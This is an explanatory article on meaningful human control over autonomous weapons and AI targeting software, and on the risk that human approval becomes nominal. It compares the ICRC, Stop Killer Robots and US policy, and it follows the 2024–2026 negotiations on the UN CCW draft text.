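# Meaningful human control over military AI and the risk of nominal human approval

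## What is meaningful human control, and how can a human approve an attack without it?

Meaningful human control is a proposed standard for the use of weapons and targeting software that help choose and attack targets. It requires a person to control each individual attack, with adequate information and in good time, and someone to answer for the result. The phrase comes from *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper on UK policy by Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on the harm weapons cause. Diplomats, lawyers and campaigners have since used it, especially in Geneva, where the parties to the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014.

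Hardly anyone defends weapons with no human control. The dispute is over how much control is enough, because a person can authorise a strike without making a real decision. Suppose software marks a building as an enemy command post and an officer has to press "approve" or "reject". If the officer cannot see why the software marked the building, has only seconds to look, or has no real authority to refuse, they will approve the strike whatever the building is. An approval is nominal when the person giving it lacks the information, time or authority to reach a different decision. Such an approval still satisfies any rule that only requires a human to take part.

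The problem takes different forms in autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross describes the existing use of such weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or attacks to a human, who makes the formal decision. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch warns that such software can degrade human judgement, partly through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

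### Where a machine can act in a targeting decision

Armed forces divide an attack into steps. Doctrines name the steps differently, but in simplified form they run from finding a target to calling off the attack. The steps a machine can take over vary with the kind of system.

| Step | Autonomous weapon system | Decision-support system |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The weapon's sensors search an area that a commander has set | Software searches surveillance and other data |
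| Identify | The weapon compares what it detects with a stored target profile | Software labels a person or object as a possible target |
| Select | The weapon picks the object it will strike | Software recommends a target, which a human can accept or reject |
| Check legality | A human must do this before activation, for anything the weapon may later strike | A human must do this for the recommended target |
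| Approve | A human approves the activation, often without knowing the exact target | A human approves a specific target |
| Attack | The weapon strikes without a further command | A human orders or carries out the strike |
| Abort | A human can step in only if the weapon has a working link and there is time | A human can call off the strike until the weapon's release |

The main difference between decision support and an autonomous weapon is when the human approves. With decision support, the human approves after the software has picked a target, so they have a specific building or person to look at, even if the reasons for the recommendation are obscure. With an autonomous weapon, the human approves a type of target, an area and a period of time before the weapon selects a specific target.

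A commander can approve an attack with a sensor-fused weapon without choosing the specific target. The commander fires it over a chosen area, its sensors look for a programmed signature such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. Article 36 (2014) pointed out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match too. It also discussed Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that can search for targets by radar. Users can confine the search to a designated area, but in Afghanistan the rules of engagement still required a human to monitor the missile until impact. Limiting the search area was evidently not enough control in a war fought among civilians.

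Most accounts treat selecting and attacking targets as the critical functions. The latest UN draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), adds identifying them. The GGE is the Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has discussed these weapons since 2017. The same hardware can fall on either side of the line between the two technologies. Article 36's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2017) describes an armed drone under direct human control that engineers reconfigure to take its targeting or release instructions from a separate computer. Although the drone itself is unchanged, it is now part of a different system, which would need a new legal review.

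### What the human has to judge

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, places three main duties on an attacker. Distinction requires the attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precaution requires those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, choose means and methods that limit civilian harm, and cancel or suspend the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

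These judgements are specific to a place and time. A bridge may be a military objective on the day a tank column is due to cross it and an ordinary bridge a week later, and no formula gives the number of civilian deaths that its destruction would justify. Article 36's *Key elements of meaningful human control* (2016) concludes from this that machines do not apply legal rules. A weapon that strikes a certain heat pattern carries out a process, and the commander must judge, before launching it, that the process is lawful in the circumstances. The argument rests on the fact that legal rules are addressed to people, so it does not depend on how good the machine is.

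The human's role is often described in relation to the "loop", the cycle of detecting, deciding and acting. A human in the loop must act before each attack can go ahead. A human on the loop supervises, and can stop, a system that attacks by itself. When humans are out of the loop, nobody can intervene between activation and impact. Decision-support systems keep a human in the loop by definition, while autonomous weapons leave the human on the loop or out of it.

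The phrase "in the loop" describes a person's position but not what the person knows. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems*, a November 2013 memorandum for CCW delegates, describes someone who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. That person is in the loop, because nothing happens until they press the button. But the light determines every attack, so a relay wired to the button would produce the same strikes.

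### The elements of control, and approval without them

Article 36 developed the phrase "meaningful human control" in response to a gap in British policy. A minister told Parliament in March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had said that it would be "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, and that this could be entirely legal. Article 36 replied that someone always sets the parameters of a weapon's mission, so a promise of human control alone excludes very little. It asked for control over individual attacks, with a positive human action to start each one, people accountable for the outcome, and adequate information, including why any specific object was identified as a target. The requirement to explain each target applies to decision-support software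 at least as well as to the weapons the paper was about.

By 2016 Article 36 had reworked these requirements into four elements. One is that the technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, meaning that it responds as its users expect, fails without causing the harm they want to avoid, and works in a way they can understand. Without these properties, the officer with the command post on the screen can rely only on the software having usually been right, which doesn't show whether it is right this time. An autonomous weapon's predictability depends as much on its surroundings as on its design. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, notes that a system that behaves predictably at sea or in the air may behave differently in a city.

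The user also needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology and the context of use. The person at the fire button has none of it. A less extreme case is an officer who receives coordinates and a label, but no evidence for the label and no information about who else is in the building. The officer can do little more than confirm that the form is complete. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon without knowing which civilian objects fit its target profile is in a similar position. In 2014, Article 36 found that neither manufacturers nor governments had published this information for sensor-fused weapons.

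Another element of meaningful human control is timely judgement and action, with the possibility of timely intervention, because information goes out of date. A commander may approve a search area while the streets are empty, and a market may have opened there by the time the weapon finds a match. The approval was informed when given, but it is worthless by the moment of impact unless someone can still stop the weapon. With decision-support systems, the more common problem is that the officer has too little time to form a view at all. A companion paper, *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), allows that for very fast systems the timely intervention may come from another system or process instead of a human. That may be realistic for missile defence, but it leaves part of the safeguard to a machine.

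The last element is accountability, which covers the commander as well as the organisations that build the technology and supply the information. Its absence is harder to see at the time, because even a nominal approval leaves a name on a record. But without accountability, the people involved don't expect to face consequences. The officer can say that the software recommended the target, and the developer can say that a human approved it, so neither has much reason to check carefully.

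Article 36 conceded that none of these elements has a defined threshold. It gave the example of a weapon that attacks an enemy group's vehicles one by one. Treating this as a single attack seems reasonable if the group is in a small area that the commander knows well. If the same vehicles are spread over an increasingly wide area, at some point the commander no longer knows enough to make a legal assessment, but existing law does not define that point. This is why the organisation insists on the word "individual". If "an attack" can cover a whole district for a week, a single approval will cover strikes that nobody has considered.

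Article 36's more recent demands follow from the same concern. Before the March 2025 session in Geneva, its *CCW GGE LAWS 26 November 2024 draft of the 'rolling text'* welcomed the general direction of the UN draft but named two major gaps. The draft did not clearly require users to adequately understand a system and its likely effects in the context of use, and it dealt too weakly with systems that target people. The note also linked automation bias to the risk of "nominal human decision-making". After the September 2025 session, Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* backed negotiations on the draft, although the text still lacked the ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons that the organisation considers critical for protecting civilians.

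In *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, Guyot and Moyes (2026) treat AI decision support as a separate problem that needs additional rules. They want governments to stop relying on AI to recommend targets until international rules are in place. They say the pattern so far has been more attacks "with scant human evaluation". They give no figures for this, so the case for their proposal depends on evidence from actual conflicts.

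### What the human is there for

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini derive what human control should involve from the purposes it serves, and they give the human three roles.

As a "fail-safe actor", the human catches failures that engineered safeguards miss. Machine perception fails in ways that human perception does not. In adversarial tests, where researchers search for inputs that fool a system, image classifiers have mistaken school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. A weapon could therefore outperform soldiers on average and still make a disastrous mistake that any soldier would have avoided.

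The human serves as an "accountability attractor", someone who can be held criminally responsible for an attack. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge, so a commander who could not have foreseen what a weapon would do has a defence. The programmer and the manufacturer also have a defence, since each played only a limited part. The state could compensate the victims, but that would not replace punishing individuals. The philosopher Susanne Burri thinks the problem is manageable if commanders use such weapons only where they can tell that killing would be lawful. Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that commanders often cannot tell on a cluttered and fast-changing battlefield.

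The human is also a "moral agency enactor", meaning that a decision to take a life should be traceable to a person who meant to take it. This is the most contestable of the three roles. Burri compares the machine to a lion, which shows its prey no disrespect, and someone who accepts the comparison will not think that dignity requires a human decision. The other two roles do not depend on this one.

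Amoroso and Tamburrini derive a rule about levels of control from these roles, adapting a scale by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first and highest level, a human selects the target and starts the attack. At the second, software suggests alternatives and a human chooses among them. At the third, software selects a target and a human approves it. At the fourth, software attacks unless a human vetoes it, and at the fifth, software does everything after activation. The top two levels are the default, and states could go lower only by international agreement for specific weapons and uses. An ordinary approve-or-reject screen is at the third level, so it falls below the default. Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept it where planners have already made the real decision, or in places without civilians, such as the high seas. But choosing among several suggestions is probably not much better,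 by itself, than approving one. An officer can pick from a list as thoughtlessly as from a single entry, and would then fill none of the three roles.

### Control spread over many hands

Merel Ekelhof, who studies how militaries choose targets, thinks most of this discussion has the wrong focus. Her *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an article on the ICRC's law and policy blog, follows an F-16 pilot sent to bomb a military compound with GPS-guided bombs on a cloudy night with heavy rain. Before take-off, the pilot receives a target package with a description, coordinates, an estimate of collateral damage and a recommended weapon. The pilot flies to where the bomb can reach the compound and presses the release when the aircraft's computer suggests, without ever seeing the target. The pilot doesn't gather intelligence or carry out a legal analysis at any stage.

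Judged by the fire-button example, this looks very much like nominal approval, even though a pilot is flying a conventional aircraft. Yet the strike was under control in an obvious sense, because intelligence staff, legal advisers and a commander had vetted the target beforehand. Ekelhof concludes that control is distributed over many people and stages, and that asking whether the operator has it may be the wrong question. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she writes of meaningful human control that "nobody knows what the concept actually means in practice". She would still keep it as a threshold for acceptable conduct, if people apply it to the whole military organisation.

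Article 36 had answered the charge of vagueness two years before her blog article. It said that "meaningful" marks a requirement whose content states still have to negotiate, and that any other adjective would need the same negotiation, including "appropriate" in the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment". UNIDIR adds that "unnecessary suffering" is a working term of IHL even though the treaties don't define it. The reply is fair, but until states agree on that content, an officer can't use the term to judge whether an approval was good enough.

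Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway* makes the opposite complaint, that the demand for information about the target and the weapon's effects only repeats what the law of armed conflict already requires. That is largely true of the duty to be informed, but this duty doesn't settle how much information is enough or how large an attack may be. Article 36 wants states to agree on those questions.

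The two sides are closer on the division of labour than they seem. Article 36 accepts that the relevant information may come from many people and machines, but says it must come together at some point so that someone can make an informed judgement. In Ekelhof's example the vetting staff make that judgement, so the pilot's ignorance does little harm. If software had generated the target and the staff had passed it on without reading it, the pilot would have had the same briefing and pressed the same switch, but nobody in the chain would have judged the strike.

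## What do the Red Cross, Stop Killer Robots and the United States each require of the human?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to ban autonomous weapons whose users cannot judge in advance what they will hit, and to restrict the rest to conditions in which users can make that judgement. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of campaign groups, asks for much the same but objects more strongly on principle to machines that target people. United States policy for its own forces calls for human judgement but does not specify how much. All three had autonomous weapons in mind, and they give much less guidance to an officer who is shown a recommended target on a screen.

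### The ICRC's bans and limits

The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 concludes that a commander who activates an autonomous weapon must first judge whether every strike it might carry out would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. The commander must also allow for foreseeable changes during that time. This seems feasible for a system that defends a ship from missiles on the open sea for an hour, but hardly feasible for one that searches a town for a week.

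The ICRC would therefore ban weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. Its main example is a weapon whose machine learning keeps changing its behaviour after activation, so that it no longer behaves as it did when the commander approved it. The ICRC argues in its position paper that such weapons may already be illegal, since IHL prohibits weapons that an attacker cannot direct at a specific military objective. In an advocacy paper, the ICRC (2026) adds that non-deterministic AI, which can respond differently to the same input, makes the problem much worse.

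A second ban would cover autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (August 2026) proposes to outlaw any that react to "the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile represents people. The wording recalls the ban on anti-personnel mines, which the ICRC treats as a precedent. A soldier who is wounded or trying to surrender is legally protected, but a sensor may not distinguish that soldier from one who is still fighting. The ICRC also expects such weapons to spread to police forces and armed groups. It "finds it difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" in which they would not pose a significant risk of violations. That position still allows for a possible lawful use, such as against an isolated position with no civilians nearby. The argument for a complete ban is that such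 uses are rare and the weapons would not stay confined to them.

For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of use. Users could operate them only where there are no civilians or civilian objects. Humans would have to supervise them and be able to intervene and switch them off in time, and the weapons would have to destroy or disable themselves where necessary.

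The limit on targets would allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of their location, purpose or use, which can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a time and then carries civilians again. A commander's decision to activate a weapon against the bus while soldiers are using it may be well informed and correct, but if the weapon strikes after the bus has returned to civilian use, it hits a protected object. More careful thought before approval would not prevent this, because the facts change afterwards. A tank, by contrast, usually remains a military objective between activation and strike.

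Under this limit, a commander could not use an autonomous weapon against a requisitioned bus, even one plainly full of soldiers, and would need a weapon for which a human chooses the target. The limit would not prevent misidentification, such as a sensor classifying a tractor as a tank. Earlier versions of the UN draft contained the limit, but the July 2026 version doesn't, and the ICRC wants it restored. The ICRC still considers the draft a sufficient basis for negotiating a binding treaty in 2027. On 18 November 2026 it warned that states must act now to preserve "meaningful human control".

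None of these proposals covers decision-support systems, which the position paper puts outside its scope. The ICRC's *Frequently asked questions* on military AI does cover them, and states that IHL applies to AI in warfare. According to the position paper, the law requires the people who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to determine whether it is lawful, and they cannot delegate this to a machine. An officer who passes on a software label without assessing it would fail in that duty. But the duty falls on the officer alone, and the ICRC's proposed treaty rules would not oblige the armed forces to give the officer enough time or to show the evidence behind a recommendation.

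### Stop Killer Robots and the objection to targeting people

Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) calls for a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and regulate the rest to ensure meaningful human control. The campaign wants states to finish negotiating within a year and to go ahead without any that block the talks.

The rules on control would impose positive duties as well as prohibitions. *Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots' March statement on the accountability section of the UN draft, supports measures to give users a "functional understanding" of their systems. It argues that nobody can be meaningfully responsible for a weapon without meaningful control over it. Article 36 lists accountability as one element of control, whereas *Box V* treats control as a precondition for accountability. The difference matters if a commander has no way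 of knowing what a weapon will do. Naming that commander as the responsible person would satisfy a rule on accountability but would not prevent the strike.

The campaign also worries that the UN talks have come to focus on compliance with existing law at the expense of broader ethical concerns. It objects to reducing people to data, which it calls digital dehumanisation. To attack a person, an autonomous weapon needs a profile to match, perhaps a body's heat or a way of moving. When it strikes someone who fits the profile, nobody has considered that individual. This objection applies even if the weapon always hits a lawful target, so better sensors would not answer it. It will therefore not persuade those who think being killed by an autonomous weapon is no more undignified than being killed by a distant artillery crew.

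The objection applies equally to software that scores people as suspected fighters and sends a list of names to an officer. Stop Killer Robots mentions reports linking military AI to serious harm to civilians in Israeli operations in Gaza and American operations in Iran, but its recommendations for the treaty concern autonomous weapons and include no rule for software that recommends targets. Guyot and Moyes of Article 36 go further and call for suspending the use of such software.

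### The American directive

The US standard is in Defense Department Directive 3000.09, first issued in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Its central rule was that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), keeps the rule almost word for word.

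The rule is mainly about design. A weapon has to make judgement possible, and the armed services must train operators to exercise it. The directive covers weapons that attack "without further intervention by an operator" and sets out how officials may approve them, so it does not require a human in the loop to make a fresh decision before each strike. It doesn't always require one on the loop either, since it treats operator-supervised weapons as only one kind of autonomous weapon. According to Lawfare, many people, including some inside the department, wrongly believe that the directive bans certain weapons, when it only determines which ones need extra review.

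Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded the text from 15 pages to 24, adding ethical principles for AI, a flowchart for officials and a working group to advise them. The revision added no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) agreed that the policy had not changed radically and called it an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks.

The extra review happens once before formal development and again before fielding. In the first review, the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the weapon. In the second, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. The first review checks that the design allows appropriate judgement in "the envisioned planning and employment processes", so the judgement may come well before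 the strike. The officials also check that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intended or, if it cannot, will break off or ask for further input. By the second review, tests must have shown that operators can exercise appropriate judgement with the actual controls and training. Breaking Defense cites a 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the extra review.

Four categories are exempt from it:

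- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attacks, if they fire only at objects
- operator-supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, again only against objects
- systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against objects

The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or mines, among other things. The ICRC, by contrast, counts mines as simple autonomous weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official responsible at the time, as saying that other policies already govern cyber systems.

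The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of urgent military need. The general rule on judgement would still apply, but senior officials would not check that the weapon complies with it. New weapons are often needed most urgently in a war, when an untested one can also do the most damage.

### What it means to select a target

The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. Software may find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, time the shot and guide the weapon in, provided the operator keeps control over the decision to select targets.

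Suppose the software marks one building and the operator accepts it after ten seconds. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement", and it expressly allows software to identify and point out potential targets. The more natural reading is therefore that the operator selected the building by accepting it, rather than that the software selected it and the operator confirmed the choice. Any acceptance then counts as a selection, however little thought went into it, so the weapon is semi-autonomous and needs no senior review. Heather Roff, an early writer on meaningful human control, saw a version of this problem in the older definition. "Is it 'detect' or 'select'?" she asked in an article by the Future of Life Institute.

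An officer who wants to see the evidence for a recommendation could cite some of the directive's other provisions. The directive calls for operators to make "informed and appropriate decisions", and it requires controls that trained people can readily understand and data sources that are transparent to the relevant personnel. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and doesn't require the operator to know why the software chose the building.

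Software that sends target lists to a planning staff is even further from these safeguards. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapon systems, and a program that only produces a list probably falls under that exclusion, even if an ordinary aircraft later bombs every address on it. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating such a targeting chain as a weapon system in its own right. A House defence bill would require Pentagon guidelines for AI that develops targets or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Of the American proposals, the bill comes closest to addressing nominal approval.

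### The rewrite ordered in 2026

The directive may already have changed. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it and ordered yearly reviews after that. The memorandum seeks faster adoption of "controllable" AI, meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor could do both without ever judging a target. In a letter to the defense secretary, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) raised concerns about a rapid rewrite and asked what would protect troops and allies if it shortened testing or curtailed commanders' judgement. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline of 3 September 2026, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to the American position.

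Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that a Pentagon AI memo from January had apparently removed the judgement requirement. That probably overstates the memo's legal effect, since in June the White House still treated the directive as the policy to update. The concern about the direction of policy has more support. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports a congressional watchdog's finding that military AI projects don't always closely follow the Pentagon's own guidelines.

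Congress may put part of the policy into law. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that in June a Senate committee approved a defence bill that stresses human judgement while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But the bill doesn't specify what that judgement would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

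### Judgement, control and the programmer

The argument for requiring "judgment" rather than "control" is that a person can have one without the other. In Article 36's example, a person at the fire button fully controls whether the weapon fires but has no basis for judging whether it should. A commander who sets up missile defences over an empty stretch of sea may judge the situation well but have almost no control over each shot. If what matters is the decision to use force, a rule about control could lead designers to add buttons that do not improve that decision. The word "appropriate" lets the level of judgement vary, as the directive does when it exempts some missile defences from senior review but not a new autonomous weapon that searches for targets.

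The American delegation in Geneva defended the US policy in 2015 as a set of extra approvals and technical requirements, in a statement quoted in *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre. Under such a policy, people exercise judgement at many points from development to use, much as they do in Ekelhof's account of the F-16 strike. The policy gives no example of too little judgement, so an outsider cannot use it to show that a ten-second approval was inadequate. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, notes that "judgement" and "control" are often used as synonyms.

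*Autonomous control is human control* makes a related argument that goes further, treating autonomy itself as a form of human control. It is a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog and doesn't represent the organisation's position. It argues that an autonomous weapon is a computer running instructions that people wrote, so its behaviour carries out a human decision process. The choice is between a human decision made live and one made earlier and stored in software. On this view, meaningful human control means whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law. That will only sometimes require a human in the loop.

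Some readers of the post objected that a programmer cannot foresee what a learning system will learn. The author replied that developers would have to constrain and test the learning in advance, but did not settle whether each significant new behaviour would need a new legal review. Readers also objected that writing software is a different kind of decision from judging that a particular object is a military objective. The author answered a similar doubt by saying that one should assess the combined effect of every form of control, including control by the live operator.

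The second objection seems to me the stronger.

The programmer may have written a good rule for recognising buses, but cannot know whether a particular bus is carrying soldiers on the day of the strike. The argument shows that people are behind everything the weapon does, which matters for responsibility, but it doesn't show that anyone judged the strike.

*Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* takes a more moderate position. It argues that existing law already provides for human control, because commanders must satisfy the law before they use any weapon, and that precautions at the planning stage are enough if the planning assumptions stay valid throughout the mission. The ICRC could accept much of this, since its limits on targets, time and area are meant to keep those assumptions valid.

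### Who may set the limits

A dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, tested whether a supplier can impose its own limits. Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, as The Next Web (2026) reports in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

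In August 2026 a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

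The White House memorandum supports the government's side of the argument, directing agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without approval. If that policy holds, the limits on American autonomous weapons will come from government rules and from Congress. Anthropic's terms would in any case have done little to prevent nominal approval. Human Rights Watch describes the company's red line as weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement, which would not exclude a weapon that fires after an officer presses "approve".

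### The three positions compared

| Party | What it requires of the human | Does it want binding law? | Does its rule reach nominal approval? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRC | Users must understand the weapon, judge every possible strike in advance, supervise it and be able to stop it | Yes, with treaty negotiations in 2027 | Largely for autonomous weapons; for decision support it relies on existing IHL |
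| Stop Killer Robots | Users must have meaningful control, including a functional understanding of the system | Yes, with negotiations lasting one year | In principle for autonomous weapons; it proposes no treaty rule for decision support |
| United States | Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" | No; the directive is internal policy, and officials can waive its reviews | Only weakly, because it sets no minimum and accepting a suggestion can count as selecting a target |

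## What have states agreed at the UN about human control?

On 4 September 2026 the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed that using lethal autonomous weapon systems requires "control and human judgement". The expert group's report containing this agreement is not binding and sets no minimum level of either. It covers systems that can attack without a human, so it probably excludes software that only recommends targets. In November the parties gave themselves two more years to work out an instrument, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

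### From expert meetings to a draft text

In 2013 the parties agreed to hold informal expert meetings (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*), which became the formal GGE in 2017 (Congressional Research Service, 2025). In 2019 the parties adopted eleven guiding principles, including that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained" (Work, 2021, *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*). An officer can be responsible for an approval given blindly, so this principle did not settle what control requires. In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" by consensus, without prejudging whether the instrument would be a treaty. The group's Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, introduced a draft called the "rolling text" in 2024 and revised it until the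 last session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026.

### What changed in the final months

The text lost several safeguards between the December 2025 draft and the adopted report, most of them in the week before adoption. *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026), an article in the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21, gives the fullest public comparison, between the 5 June draft and the published report.

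| Subject | December 2025 draft | June 2026 draft | Adopted report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgement" |
| Weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate and limit | Use prohibited | Use prohibited | No separate prohibition |
| Number of engagements | One of the limits states should set | One of the limits | Absent |
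| Changes to targets or mission parameters | No significant change without human intervention | No substantial change unless a human makes or approves it | Absent, according to Hankyoreh 21 |
| Predictability and explainability | No such terms, but testing and training so that people understand the system | States must be able to predict, rely on, trace and explain how the system works | None of these terms, but people must be able to understand its use and effects |
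| Review of modified weapons | Included | Included | Absent |

The change in word order caused one of the sharpest disputes. Hankyoreh 21 reports that Pakistan had proposed a distinction between judgement and control in 2025. Under this proposal, judgement means deciding whether a target is lawful and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. Control means being able to act on that decision by starting, changing or stopping the attack. An officer with two seconds to look at a screen therefore cannot exercise judgement, and one who has no real authority to refuse does not have control.

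*Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a machine-made and unofficial United Nations transcript, records a debate on 1 September 2026 about a United States proposal from an earlier session to change "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel argued that the old wording encouraged people to read it as requiring continuing human control of the weapon while it operates. The United Kingdom said that human mechanisms are only one part of control, which also includes how armed forces govern the equipment itself. Pakistan replied that the new order suggests a machine could control itself. Norway, Ireland and Portugal were also reluctant to accept the change, and China asked for the old wording back. Belgium pointed out that even the old wording was a retreat from "meaningful human control", which many delegations had wanted at the start.

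The order of the words probably matters less than a condition the Chair attached to them in that debate. People could exercise control "directly or indirectly", provided they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that it would comply with the law. Pakistan saw a loophole, because a state could meet the requirement by making that determination in good faith before launch, even if no one could restrain the weapon afterwards. Nigeria warned that indirect control must not permit "nominal or ineffective human involvement", and Bangladesh feared that the human role would become merely remote or procedural.

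Ireland proposed that people must also be able to act on their judgement throughout the system's operation. Singapore objected that in air defence a threat can arrive within seconds, too fast for anyone to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point beyond which no one can call it off. Norway said the proposal did not mean constant control, only that a person who has to reassess an attack must be able to act on the result. This only partly answers Singapore's objection, because if the law requires a fresh judgement during those seconds, the commander would still be unable to act on it.

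### The limits on a single approval

A cap on the number of engagements would have addressed Article 36's worry that one approval can cover many strikes. Under such a cap, a commander might authorise a weapon for ten engagements, after which someone would have to look at the situation again. By 1 September the Chair had removed the cap from the draft. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" covered the cap but wanted it restored as practical guidance. Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the same, while Denmark welcomed the deletion. China thought listing scale, duration and area was already too restrictive.

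The clause on mission parameters dealt with a different failure, in which a human approves a mission and the weapon then changes it. Israel said that lawful updates could happen within preset limits without a human acting in real time, and proposed to forbid only changes that would violate IHL. The United States called the clause problematic in practice and in law. Belgium wanted to tighten it by requiring approval from "a human operating the system". Under the looser wording, the weapon could have proposed a new set of targets, and someone at the manufacturer with no view of the battlefield could have approved them.

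It is not entirely clear when this clause was removed. On the last afternoon, according to a United Nations transcript, Türkiye still referred to a paragraph 36D in connection with mission parameters that a human has authorised. Delegations returned for a closing session that evening and may have dropped the clause then, or kept a weaker one that Hankyoreh 21 did not count as the same safeguard.

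### Predictability and foreseeable effects

The dispute over predictability bears most directly on whether a human's approval is informed. According to the UN transcript for 2 September, Russia said it did not understand what predictability, traceability and explainability meant or how anyone would apply them. India and Israel raised similar doubts, according to Hankyoreh 21. A delegate from the University of Nottingham then offered definitions. Traceability, for example, would mean recording and preserving a system's inputs, outputs and behaviour so that investigators could reconstruct them. Türkiye objected that nobody can demand absolute predictability of a system that learns, and Pakistan answered that nobody was asking for it. Australia and Singapore would have accepted "adequately" or "sufficiently" predictable, according to the UN transcript of a later sitting.

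Pakistan gave the best argument for keeping the terms. The draft asked people to judge an attack by its anticipated effects, which they can do only if they can predict what the weapon will do. Investigators also need a record of why the weapon acted as it did if they are to hold anyone to account. The objection that the terms were vague had some merit, but definitions were available by the time the group dropped the terms.

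The text still requires that people can understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons. In another United Nations transcript, the Chair explained on 3 September that understanding is difficult to ensure, so the text would ensure only that a system "can be understood". A weapon might meet that standard if its manufacturer's engineers understood it, even if the officer using it did not. The December draft also called for training, understandable interfaces and measures against automation bias, which would help the officer more. Armenia still welcomed safeguards on bias in the revised text of 3 September.

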